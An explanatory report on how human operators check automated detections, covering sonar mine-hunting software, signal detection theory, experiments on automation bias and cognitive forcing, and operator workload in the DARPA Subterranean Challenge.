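Automated target recognition marks the recording, typically with a box or circle around anything mine-like, and the operator accepts or rejects each mark. DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)* reports that operators of the Navy's newer towed sonar still analyse the recording after the vehicle returns. That delay may shrink, as a company announcement in Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026) describes software that classifies objects aboard the vehicle during the survey.

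Divers may have to approach a mark once it is confirmed. During the clearance of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, sonar vehicles searched for suspicious objects. Citing the Financial Times, Stephen (2026) reports in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* that divers, working mostly at night, could then swim up to a suspected mine and attach a charge. Robotic craft could also do this. At this stage, a false alarm can mean a dangerous dive to a rock, while a missed mine stays in the shipping lane.

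The operator also searches the parts of the recording that the software left unmarked, so this check can catch misses as well as false alarms. But Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, warn that an operator who sees a mark may stop looking, assuming the software has already found everything.

### Why navies accept so many false alarms

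Signal detection theory distinguishes how well an observer, whether a person or a program, can tell a mine from clutter from how readily the observer classifies an object as a mine. A count of errors combines the two.

Suppose the software gives each object a score for how mine-like it looks. The scores for clutter form a bell curve, and the scores for mines form another with a higher average. The curves overlap, so some rocks score higher than some mines. Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the observer can't tell mines from clutter. The criterion is the score above which the observer reports a mine. For software, this is the detection threshold. Moving it changes the number of hits (mines correctly reported) and false alarms, but not d′.

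Both quantities follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A criterion of 0 favours neither answer, and a negative one means the observer favours "mine". The table applies the formulas to two settings of simulated mine-detection software from an experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021). Each setting covers 100 sonar images, half of which contain a mine.

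| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 50 mines | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms, out of 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Correct answers, out of 100 | 83 | 83 |
| d′ | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| Criterion | 0.20 | −0.29 |

At the higher threshold, the hit rate is 0.78 and the false alarm rate is 0.12. The difference between their z values, 0.772 and −1.175, is 1.95, which measures how well the software tells mines from clutter. At the lower threshold, the software finds six more mines and raises six more false alarms. It labels more objects as mines but is no better at telling mines from clutter.

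Six false alarms for six mines is a good trade, but mines are much rarer at sea. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 mine-sized objects, of which 10 are mines. Lowering the threshold would raise the average number of mines found from 7.8 to 9, and the number of false alarms from about 119 to about 238. That is about 99 more false alarms for each additional mine found. Lowering the threshold is still worthwhile if missing a mine is more than 99 times as bad as examining a harmless object, which it easily could be when a ship's crew is at risk. Knocton and colleagues write that navies typically choose a low threshold for this reason, although the settings of working systems are secret.

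Lowering the threshold also reduces the share of marks shown to the operator that are real mines. In the same survey, this share falls from about one in 16 at the higher threshold to one in 27 at the lower. Researchers call it the positive predictive value. As it falls, people become less willing to act on a system's alerts and may come to ignore even the correct ones, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect.

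### Telling operators the false alarm rate

Knocton and colleagues tested whether warning people about the false alarms would help. They recruited 70 adults from Dalhousie University in Canada, with an average age of 20 and no experience of sonar. The researchers inserted artificial mines into images of the seabed, adjusting each mine to match the noise around it. For each image, participants clicked either on a mine or on a box labelled "NO MINE".

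After training with feedback, each participant completed two blocks of 50 images without the software and two blocks of 100 with it, one at each threshold in the table. Half the participants started with the low false alarm rate and half with the high one. Nobody received feedback during these blocks. Before each block with the software, the experimenters told an informed group whether it would produce many or few false alarms and gave a percentage. They told an uninformed group only that the software was imperfect and that its false alarm rate could change.

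When the software marked more objects, the uninformed participants became more willing to say "mine", and their average criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed participants' average fell only from 1.12 to 1.09, a difference that could be due to chance. The informed group also reported more trust in the software, though group membership accounted for only about 6% of the variation in trust.

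The people who trusted the software more were less influenced by its setting, so greater trust did not mean greater reliance. More false alarms did not reduce either group's trust in the software, although the researchers had expected they would.

Disclosure did not make the informed group better at telling mines from clutter, faster, or more confident in its own ability. The software itself did not help much either. Without it, participants got 70% of images right in their first block and 84% in their second, after practice. With it, they got 81% right at the higher threshold and 82% at the lower. The software alone would have scored 83%. A person who is right 84% of the time would have scored about 90% by combining their own judgement perfectly with the software's marks, if the two had made independent errors.

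Knocton and colleagues advise caution with high false alarm rates because sensitivity was significantly worse at the lower threshold than in the second block without software. But the evidence that the false alarms caused this is thin, since sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two thresholds and raw accuracy was slightly better at the lower one.

They also treat the uninformed group's shift as probable automation bias, since mines were equally common in both blocks. Whether a steady criterion is better depends on why someone lowered the threshold. If a commander lowered it because a missed mine would be a disaster, the operator should be readier to say "mine" too. An operator who hears about the false alarms and compensates for them could dismiss some of the extra mines the commander wanted to find.

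The wording of the disclosure may also matter. The script told participants to expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of trials, but those were the rates among images without a mine. Across all images, the rates were 12% and 6%. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies try giving operators the positive predictive value instead. A statement such as "one mark in 27 is a mine" would tell operators how likely a mark is to be correct, which they can't work out from "24% false alarms" alone.

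### Trained operators awake for a day

Smith and colleagues recruited 41 active-duty American military personnel with formal training in undersea threat detection, then excluded five who might have slept during the study, leaving 36. Each operator searched sonar recordings from practice missions, to which the researchers had added artificial targets. Every recording contained five targets of the type the operator was told to find and five of other types. Software circled possible targets of the assigned type. Its exact hit and false alarm rates are secret, but they were similar to those of systems in service.

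The operators worked four sessions, at 7 am, 6 pm, 12:30 am and 7 am the next day, and went without caffeine, nicotine and naps throughout. Each had the software in three sessions and worked without it in either the first or the second. Their average alertness scores, from a wristband and a model of fatigue, were 83 before the first session, 87 before the second, 69 before the third and 58 before the last. Scores below 70 indicate impairment.

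The software did not help operators who were alert find more targets. They found 79.4% with it and 78.7% without it. They took an average of 103 minutes with the software and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference in time was weak. False alarm rates were also similar, at 82% with the software and 80% without. Smith and colleagues counted a correct rejection only when an operator rejected a false mark or correctly labelled a target of another type. They did not count rocks that operators rightly scrolled past, so the rates do not mean that operators mistook four-fifths of the seabed's rocks for mines.

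While alert, the operators accepted 27% of the false marks and rejected 22% of the correct ones. By the error formula, a check like this reduces total error whenever more than about 23% of marks are wrong, which is almost certain when the threshold is low and there are few mines. But if operators treated the marks in the 1,000-object survey the same way, they would remove about 174 of the 238 false alarms and also discard about two of the nine mines that the software had found, which is more than the 1.2 mines gained by lowering the threshold.

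Detection held steady as the operators tired. With the software, they found 79% of targets when alert, 80.5% after midnight and 78.3% the next morning. Their false alarm rate fell to about 73%, and they worked faster, finishing in 73 minutes by the last session. The experiment did not test whether the software protected them from fatigue, because nobody worked without it at night. Smith and colleagues doubt that it did, because trained operators in their earlier study maintained their performance through a similar night without software. They think expertise and practice are more likely explanations.

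The operators were worse at recognizing their own errors in the last session than when they were alert. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5. Ratings for real targets stayed at about 3.6, but the average for false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46. The chance that a randomly chosen correct detection had a higher rating than a randomly chosen false alarm, counting ties as half, fell from 75% to 70%, where 50% would mean that the ratings did not distinguish between them. The evidence for both changes was moderate.

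Commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a contact. If a commander sends a diver to every contact rated 3 or higher, a rule that worked well with rested operators, more divers will be sent to rocks as the ratings for false alarms drift upwards. The commander would have little warning, because tired operators find as many targets as before, work faster and sound just as sure about the real ones. Their ratings are still somewhat informative, but a 3 from a tired operator is weaker evidence than a 3 from a rested one. Ratings also can't help with mines that an operator, tired or rested, scrolls past.

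Fatigue is a plausible cause, since other research has found that lack of sleep impairs people's judgement of their own decisions. But the sessions with tired operators always came last, so repetition could have contributed. Trust in the software fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, and the cause is uncertain for the same reason. The operators accepted and rejected its marks at much the same rates as before, so here too reliance did not fall with trust.

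### From the experiments to a minefield

Knocton and colleagues point out that experienced operators would recognise many of the software's mistakes that novices miss. Their results are therefore a weak guide to how well a naval crew would detect mines. The trained operators in the American experiment resemble a naval crew much more closely, but they too worked in a quiet booth where mistakes endangered nobody.

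Because the mines were artificial, both teams knew for certain what was in each image, which is rarely possible in a real survey. However, the American operators knew which target types to expect. An operator who does well on familiar shapes could fail to recognize an unfamiliar mine half buried in mud.

A bigger problem is that mines were far more common in both experiments than they are on real missions. Half of the Canadian images contained a mine, and every American recording contained ten targets, whereas Smith and colleagues write that operators in the field often inspect an entire set of recordings without finding one. Both experiments probably overstate how many of the mines present an operator would find. Also, when mines are rare, a larger share of the software's marks are false alarms. In the Canadian experiment, 87% of marks were real mines at the higher threshold and 79% at the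 lower. The finding that extra false alarms did not damage trust is therefore weak evidence about a system whose marks are nearly always wrong.

Naval trials ought to fill this gap, but the public results are sparse. In 2019 the Navy tested Knifefish, an underwater vehicle whose recordings go through machine-learning software, near the entrance to Boston harbour. DOT&E judged that it needed further development. The waters resembled those where the developers had trained the software, and the test mines were types they had used in development. The trial produced no data on whether the system could tell mines from clutter, which is what d′ measures.

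A larger trial followed off southern California in August 2022, using a littoral combat ship with a set of mine-hunting equipment. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* gave no performance figures while analysis continued. The fiscal 2025 edition records no further operational tests that year and too little data on two airborne components to judge the whole package. Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University, has said that the systems reported both more and fewer mines than were present in the Californian trial, despite clear water. Two retired captains interviewed for Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) doubted that the equipment could match the old minesweepers, while a third, once a sceptic, now expects it to succeed. These sources do not separate the software's errors from the operators'.

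The Hormuz clearance was a real test of sonar operators, but its results show little about how well they find mines. Stephen reports that shipping executives were confident that the southern route was clear and that maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes. Iran claimed that a tanker had hit two mines there in August. Nobody outside Iran knows for certain how many mines it laid. The International Maritime Organization put the number at about 80, while some analysts saw no clear evidence in satellite images for some of Iran's claims. Without a reliable count, nobody can calculate the share of mines the operators found, and ships may have passed safely either because the operators found the mines or because there were few to find.

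Meanwhile, the software is starting to change faster. In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its work on mine-detection AI. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, reports the company's claim that it has cut the time needed to teach the software a new type of mine from as much as six months to days. Faster updates would be valuable in a strait full of unfamiliar mines, but an operator who had spent months learning which rocks the software mistakes for mines might have to start again after an update. The Navy could tell operators the new false alarm rate after each update, but it would first have to measure that rate on the seabed they were about to search.

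## Experiments on accepting wrong advice

After an accident, nobody can know what the operator would have decided without the software's label. In an experiment, researchers can record people's answers before and after showing them advice. If someone switches from the right answer to a wrong one, the advice probably caused the error.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used this method on a task much like the one the Patriot crews faced. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants practised on five aircraft with immediate feedback and no time limit, then judged ten more with some features hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each.

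In eight of the nine experimental conditions, participants then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, described in the instructions as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The advice was right in half of these conditions. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and gave no second answer.

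Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure understates the adviser's influence, because advice that agrees with a first answer gives no reason to change it. Since the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted about half of all first answers, however accurate they were. If people changed their answers only when contradicted, they did so in about 46% of the rounds where the advice contradicted them. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers record a first answer to distinguish relying on an AI from happening to agree with it.

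Many participants had little reason to keep their own answers. On average, they got 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, even one that is right only half the time. After AI advice, participants who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers in just over 25% of rounds, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

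Experience with AI had a less regular effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They attribute the peak to people who know a little about AI overestimating how well they understand it. The estimate for the highest scores is based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

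People who change their answers less often are not necessarily better at choosing when to change them. Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at people who had done badly in practice and counted the switches to AI advice that turned a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. Among those with the least AI background, about half of these switches were improvements, no better than chance. Among those with the most, nearly 70% were improvements. This difference is better evidence that experience helps than the fall in switching is.

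### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Participants identified each aircraft by its wing taper, wing tips and tail. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

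The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, but the rounds counted seem to include some in which the advice was right. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

The real gap may be even wider, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets got 77% of their practice aircraft right, and the public got 52%. If both groups were as accurate in the test as in practice, the cadets gave up about one in ten of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the public gave up about one in three.

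Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. But these rates are probably far too high. The researchers describe analysing rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, yet they count 516 such rounds for the cadets, close to the 524 expected for all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice. About 258 of those would have had right advice, so the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct suggestions. People who are right three times in four can't disagree with correct advice that often. The analysis probably counted cadets who were already right, and kept their answer, as having rejected the advice. If so, the experiment provides very weak evidence on willingness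 to accept right advice, though its evidence on resistance to wrong advice is good.

Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but other differences between the groups may also explain it. The cadets were volunteers from one country, 72% of them were men, and they took the test three years after the public did. Neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group membership, so the results don't show that teaching people about AI would protect them. The design also left out errors of omission, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice.

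The cadets paid more attention than the public to how the experimenters described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which is fair given what the cadets knew, although both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be right. An operator who has learned to rely on such descriptions depends on the honesty of whoever writes them.

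### When rejecting takes more work than approving

Keeping an answer and changing it were equally easy in the aircraft task, but they may not be on a working display. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this difference on 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure presented as extracted by an AI, though the researchers had prepared the figures and planted errors in some. Everyone could approve a figure with one click. Half could also reject one with a click, while the other half had to find the correct value and type it in.

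Participants who had to type the value let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Suppose an air-defence screen lets an operator approve the label "hostile" with one click but opens a form if the operator rejects it. The form will probably make the operator less likely to reject a correct label, but it will also make the operator more likely to approve an attack on a friendly aircraft. Overall accuracy could stay the same if these effects offset each other.

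Good record-keeping can create the same problem. If operators must give a reason for each override, as the ICO's advice implies, but not for an approval, approving is always quicker. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another correct it. A simpler option is to let operators reject with one click, which stops the machine at once, and write the reason later. Managers could also ask operators to explain a random sample of their approvals.

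How often participants caught errors depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Slowing people down or making rejection easier is unlikely to help much with errors they don't know how to recognise.

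People with negative attitudes to AI let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, although they also overturned more correct figures. However, Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, and the AI's figures were wrong in four of them. Suspicion helps when most of the AI's output is wrong, but with a system that errs 2% of the time, the same people might do more harm than good.

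### One operator and four drones

In those experiments, people judged one item at a time. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 people each supervised four simulated drones at once. The drones photographed soldiers along several routes, and the operator had to make sure each soldier was correctly labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of the five-minute mission, the operator chose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy.

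Each participant flew four missions, with a different division of work each time:

- *Manual:* the drone found a target and the operator labelled it.
- *Advice:* the drone suggested a label, but the operator still had to select one.
- *Consent:* the drone selected a label, which the operator confirmed or changed. This is a human check.
- *Veto:* the drone's label took effect at once, and the operator could change it afterwards. There was no waiting period before the label took effect.

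The drones missed two targets in each mission and, except in the manual condition, mislabelled two more. Participants knew the drones were about 90% reliable.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong routes chosen, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

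Consent and veto did better than the other two arrangements on accuracy, workload and distress, but did not differ significantly from each other. Of the 26 targets in the study's count, the drones alone would have got 22 (85%) right. The operators therefore added about one correct target per mission under either consent or veto.

The averages don't show the difference in which errors people caught. As the drones took over more of the work, a larger share of participants left mislabelled targets uncorrected. That share was highest under veto, where operators also found the fewest missed targets. Rebensky and colleagues attribute this to complacency and recommend consent for identifying targets. Their interpretation is reasonable, but each mission had only two mislabelled targets, and consent and veto differed by a single wrong route.

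Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four arrangements, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed that operators corrected fewer mistakes under veto. The researchers excluded six people as outliers because of their trust scores or the number of photographs they took by hand, which the study used to measure distrust. This may have removed some of the people most inclined to follow the drones blindly or to ignore them.

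### Are lay participants to blame?

Most people in these experiments were not professionals, and their mistakes had no real consequences. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspect that these conditions account for much of the automation bias in published research. They count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks that matched their work.

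Ziadeh and Knoche say that five of the studies that did find automation bias used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, where people earn more by hurrying. Two gave experts a task unlike their real work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. These counts are approximate because they add up to ten, while the survey's list has nine entries, including one study listed twice.

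The studies differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to make predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. This is harder than judging what a picture shows, and difficulty alone could make people rely on the AI. A study of only a few experts can also miss a real effect.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. An AI's labels were right on 80% of the items. On the items it got wrong, seeing its label raised the trained tutors' error rate from 52% to 66% and the online workers' from 54% to 76%.

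But the tutors also overrode the AI more often when it was right, and their overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 75% for the online workers. Both groups would have done better by accepting every label. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the online workers, so their training had made them more independent without making them better at this task. Operators whose expertise gives them an advantage over the software might do better.

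Laziness is also a poor explanation for the online workers' results. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the two groups spent on each item. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance at an accuracy bonus, which made no meaningful difference. But the bonus was only £0.75 for the top tenth, so the result doesn't show how people would act with lives at stake.

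Professionals also accept wrong advice. The cadets still followed some, and even rested sonar operators accepted false marks from their software. The objection is a good reason not to use error rates from online workers as estimates for a control room, but it does not justify assuming that trained operators will catch wrong advice, especially if their employer has never tested them.

### Judging before seeing the label

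One remedy is to ask for the operator's own judgement first. In the chemical plant, the operator would look at the pipe joint and record "leak" or "sound" before the software's label appeared. The robot would act if the two agreed; otherwise, the operator would look again or ask a colleague.

According to Ziadeh and Knoche, several studies found that people relied more on an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. When they formed a view first, they relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. This method also leaves a record of the operator's first view, so if technicians later open the joint, the plant can see whether the operator gave up a right answer or was wrong from the start.

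Having the operator judge each joint before seeing the AI's answer saves no labour, because the operator has to examine every joint as if there were no AI. People may also defend their first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from an AI's. A one-unit rise in confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the effect was not simply due to confident people being right more often. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people.

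When the AI is more accurate than the operator, an operator who rejects its answer will usually be wrong. Suppose the leak detector misclassifies 2% of joints, the operator working alone misclassifies 10%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 11.6% of joints, and the operator will be right in only about one in six of those disagreements. An operator who always kept their first answer would have a 10% error rate, five times the detector's. Operators should therefore respond to a disagreement by looking for new evidence, such as a second camera angle, instead of simply keeping their own answer.

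Concern about how they look to others can lead people to reject good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people answered first and could then revise if an AI disagreed, knowing that it was right 85% of the time. When the experiment heightened their concern about their image, the rate at which they followed the AI fell by 4.5 percentage points and their performance fell by 2.7 points. The answers they kept instead were right only about a quarter of the time. Operators who fear seeming to approve labels without checking them might reject correct ones for the same reason.

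Time pressure matters too. In the hurried road-traffic experiment, people who judged first and then reconsidered made more errors than people working alone.

### Forcing people to deliberate

Having people judge a case before they see the AI's classification is one of several interface steps known as cognitive forcing, which interrupt a quick, habitual response so that a person has to think. Aviation checklists and "time-outs" before a medical diagnosis work in a similar way.

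*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three "forcing" designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

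When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% in the forcing designs. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with forcing. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Accuracy across all questions did not differ significantly between the ordinary designs (56%) and forcing (57%). These figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If the same gains and losses applied elsewhere, forcing would reduce total errors only where the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a system that is wrong 2% of the time, forcing would add far more errors than it removed. It could still be worthwhile where approving a wrong label is much more harmful than rejecting a right one, such as when approval launches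 a missile.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes from earlier research that people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. But milder prompts may not stop people from accepting wrong advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that reflective questions made people think more critically about an AI's suggestions, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence, as some robots do, worked better in that study.

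The delay may determine where an operation can use forcing. A sonar analyst working from a recording can spend an extra 30 seconds on a doubtful object. The plant operator who gets four reports a minute can't wait that long for every joint, but could for the few labels that would shut down a whole unit. For a Patriot crew with a minute or less to decide, a 30-second wait would use at least half the time.

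## Search robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge was a three-year, $82 million contest in which teams sent robots into mines, tunnels and caves to find people and objects. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. Only one person on each team could communicate with the robots during a run. This operator had to manage several robots and confirm or reject their detections, so the contest is a good test of human verification when the verifier has another demanding job.

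The robots and their software date from 2021 and 2022. Newer detectors would probably raise fewer false alarms, but the operator would still have limited time to review detections.

### Forty-five submissions for forty objects

DARPA hid 40 objects in the final course, including mannequins that stood for survivors, backpacks, ropes, mobile phones and gas-filled rooms. Each team had an hour to find them and scored a point when the operator named an object's type correctly and gave its position to within five metres. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* that each team could make only 45 submissions, which gave operators a strong reason to check detections carefully. Earlier rounds had allowed 40 submissions for 20 objects.

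The human check therefore determined which detections were submitted, while the robots kept exploring regardless of the operator's decision. Approving a false alarm used up one of the 45 submissions, and rejecting a real object could lose a point. The operator learned immediately whether a submission had scored, whereas a sonar operator searching for mines almost never learns immediately whether a classification was correct.

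How strict the operator should be depends on how many submissions remain. Suppose three are left and the operator expects at least three more detections, each 80% likely to be right. Submitting a detection that is only 30% likely to be right would gain 0.3 points on average but give up the 0.8 expected from a later one. If the hour is nearly over and ten submissions are left, the same detection is worth submitting, because unused submissions earn nothing.

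Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022) report in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* that CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, tied for first place with CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, at 23 points each. Speed also mattered, because the tie-break favoured the team that had scored its last point earlier. CERBERUS had done so with more than a minute left and CSIRO with less than 30 seconds left, so CERBERUS won the $2 million prize.

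### From a camera image to a submission

On a CERBERUS robot, a neural network drew a box around a possible object in the camera image. The robot's software then traced lines from the pixels in the box into a 3D map. It set the object's position to the median of the points where those lines met a surface, and drew a sphere around it. Later detections inside the sphere counted as the same object, and each one updated the probability that the object was, say, a backpack. When that probability passed a threshold, the robot sent the operator a report, and it sent only one report about each object. If the robot was out of radio range, it stored the report until it reconnected.

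Repeated detections can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rope is at a given spot, and the detector is four times as likely to mark a rope when one is there as when none is. One mark raises the probability to 31%, two to 64% and four to 97%. This calculation assumes that the marks are independent evidence, so it doesn't apply to marks from ten pictures of the same wall.

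Robots from the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE reported an object only after detecting it five to ten times in roughly the same place, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023). This kind of filtering removes momentary mistakes but not consistent ones. The detector still mistook many white walls for vents, probably because the vent in its training pictures had white sides.

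It can also remove real objects. One fire extinguisher was visible to a single MARBLE camera for a few frames, too few to trigger a report.

Even so, filtering on the robot has a big advantage over raising the detection threshold. CSIRO's detectors worked in places unlike those in their training data, so the team had to accept many false alarms to find enough objects. Sending every detection would have overwhelmed the operator. Robinson and colleagues write that, for the final, the team's robots tracked the position of each detected object and sent far fewer reports, while the threshold stayed low.

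When a report arrived, the CERBERUS operator's computer played a sound and showed the camera image, with a box around the object and a label giving its supposed type. The operator could accept the report, reject it or change the type. Accepting it put a pin on the map, and the operator then clicked the pin to submit the object or delete it. The pin turned green if the submission scored and red if it failed. Approving a report therefore took more steps than rejecting it, the reverse of the emissions experiment in which people had to type a correction.

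### What MARBLE's operator caught and missed

MARBLE came third in the final with 18 points. Its four robots sent the operator 21 reports of objects seen by camera. Ten were false alarms, and five of the 11 correct reports repeated objects that had already scored. The object-by-object account suggests that each repeat occurred when a robot passed an object the team had already found with another robot. Filtering on each robot separately can't prevent such repeats.

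Almost half of the visual reports were wrong, but the operator submitted few false alarms. Biggie and colleagues counted four false submissions in the whole run, but their full list contains five: three for gas, one for a backpack in an unclear picture, and one for a fire extinguisher that the operator accidentally submitted twice. The backpack is listed as coming from a robot's report, so the operator may have accepted one of the ten false visual alarms.

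Yet rejecting the false alarms probably gained the team nothing, because it finished with 11 unused submissions, enough to have submitted all ten. One of them would have scored. A robot had mistaken a bucket for a vent, but a real vent was just above it, 1.24 metres from the reported position. The operator never noticed this report. Another, which the operator rejected as false, was 3.93 metres from a real vent according to DARPA's map, though the map may have been off by about two metres. But the operator could not have known during the run how many submissions the team would need.

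The team wasted far more submissions on objects that its cameras could not identify. The robots detected phones and a cube-shaped beacon by their Bluetooth signals, and gas by the level of carbon dioxide. When a reading was high enough, the robot reported its own position.

| | Seen by camera | Detected by radio signal or gas sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 13 | 21 |
| Scored | 11 | 7 |
| Right type, but more than 5 metres off | 0 | 11 |
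| Other failures | 2 | 3 |

The operator could compare the label with a picture for objects seen by camera, and the robot's position estimate was accurate. For other objects, the operator had only a sensor reading and a map, and two-thirds of those submissions failed. The operator used the failures as clues, with mixed success. The operator combined the positions two robots reported for one phone and scored on the team's fourth attempt, but the team's three attempts at one cube were about 8, 12 and 20 metres off.

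The operator contributed most by finding objects that the robots had not reported. Eleven of MARBLE's 18 points came from robot reports that the operator submitted unchanged, and two from reports whose position the operator corrected. The other five came from objects that the operator spotted in the robots' video, four of them live and one in stored images near the end. The robots later reported one of these five, but their detectors never found the other four. The team had not originally planned to use video and added it late.

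The same operator overlooked three other objects, although pictures of them had reached the base station. One was the vent above the bucket. Another was a vent that a robot had in view for 33 seconds while the operator attended to other robots. The third was a helmet in stored images that the operator had no time to review. Biggie and colleagues attribute all three misses to workload.

But some of that work earned points. The operator spent four minutes driving one robot by remote control through a narrow cave passage, which led to two points, and ten minutes driving another through fog, which led to six. An operator who stayed at the screen to check every picture might have found the three overlooked objects but lost those eight points. Another 15 objects were in parts of the course that no MARBLE robot reached, so exploring further could have gained more points than better checking.

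### Designing the screen for a busy operator

Biggie and colleagues also blame poor notification design for the unnoticed vent report. CERBERUS's sound alert might have helped, though neither team tested this. In the earlier rounds, the CERBERUS operator used several computers to control different robots and review objects, and operator errors made up a significant fraction of the team's mistakes. For the final, the team moved everything to one computer with two screens.

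CERBERUS also let only one selected robot send camera images at a time, to help the operator concentrate and to save radio bandwidth. MARBLE's operator could watch live video from two robots and spotted four objects that way. Restricting the video reduces distraction but gives the operator fewer chances to spot objects the detectors miss. The final scores don't show which arrangement was better, because the teams had different robots and explored different parts of the course.

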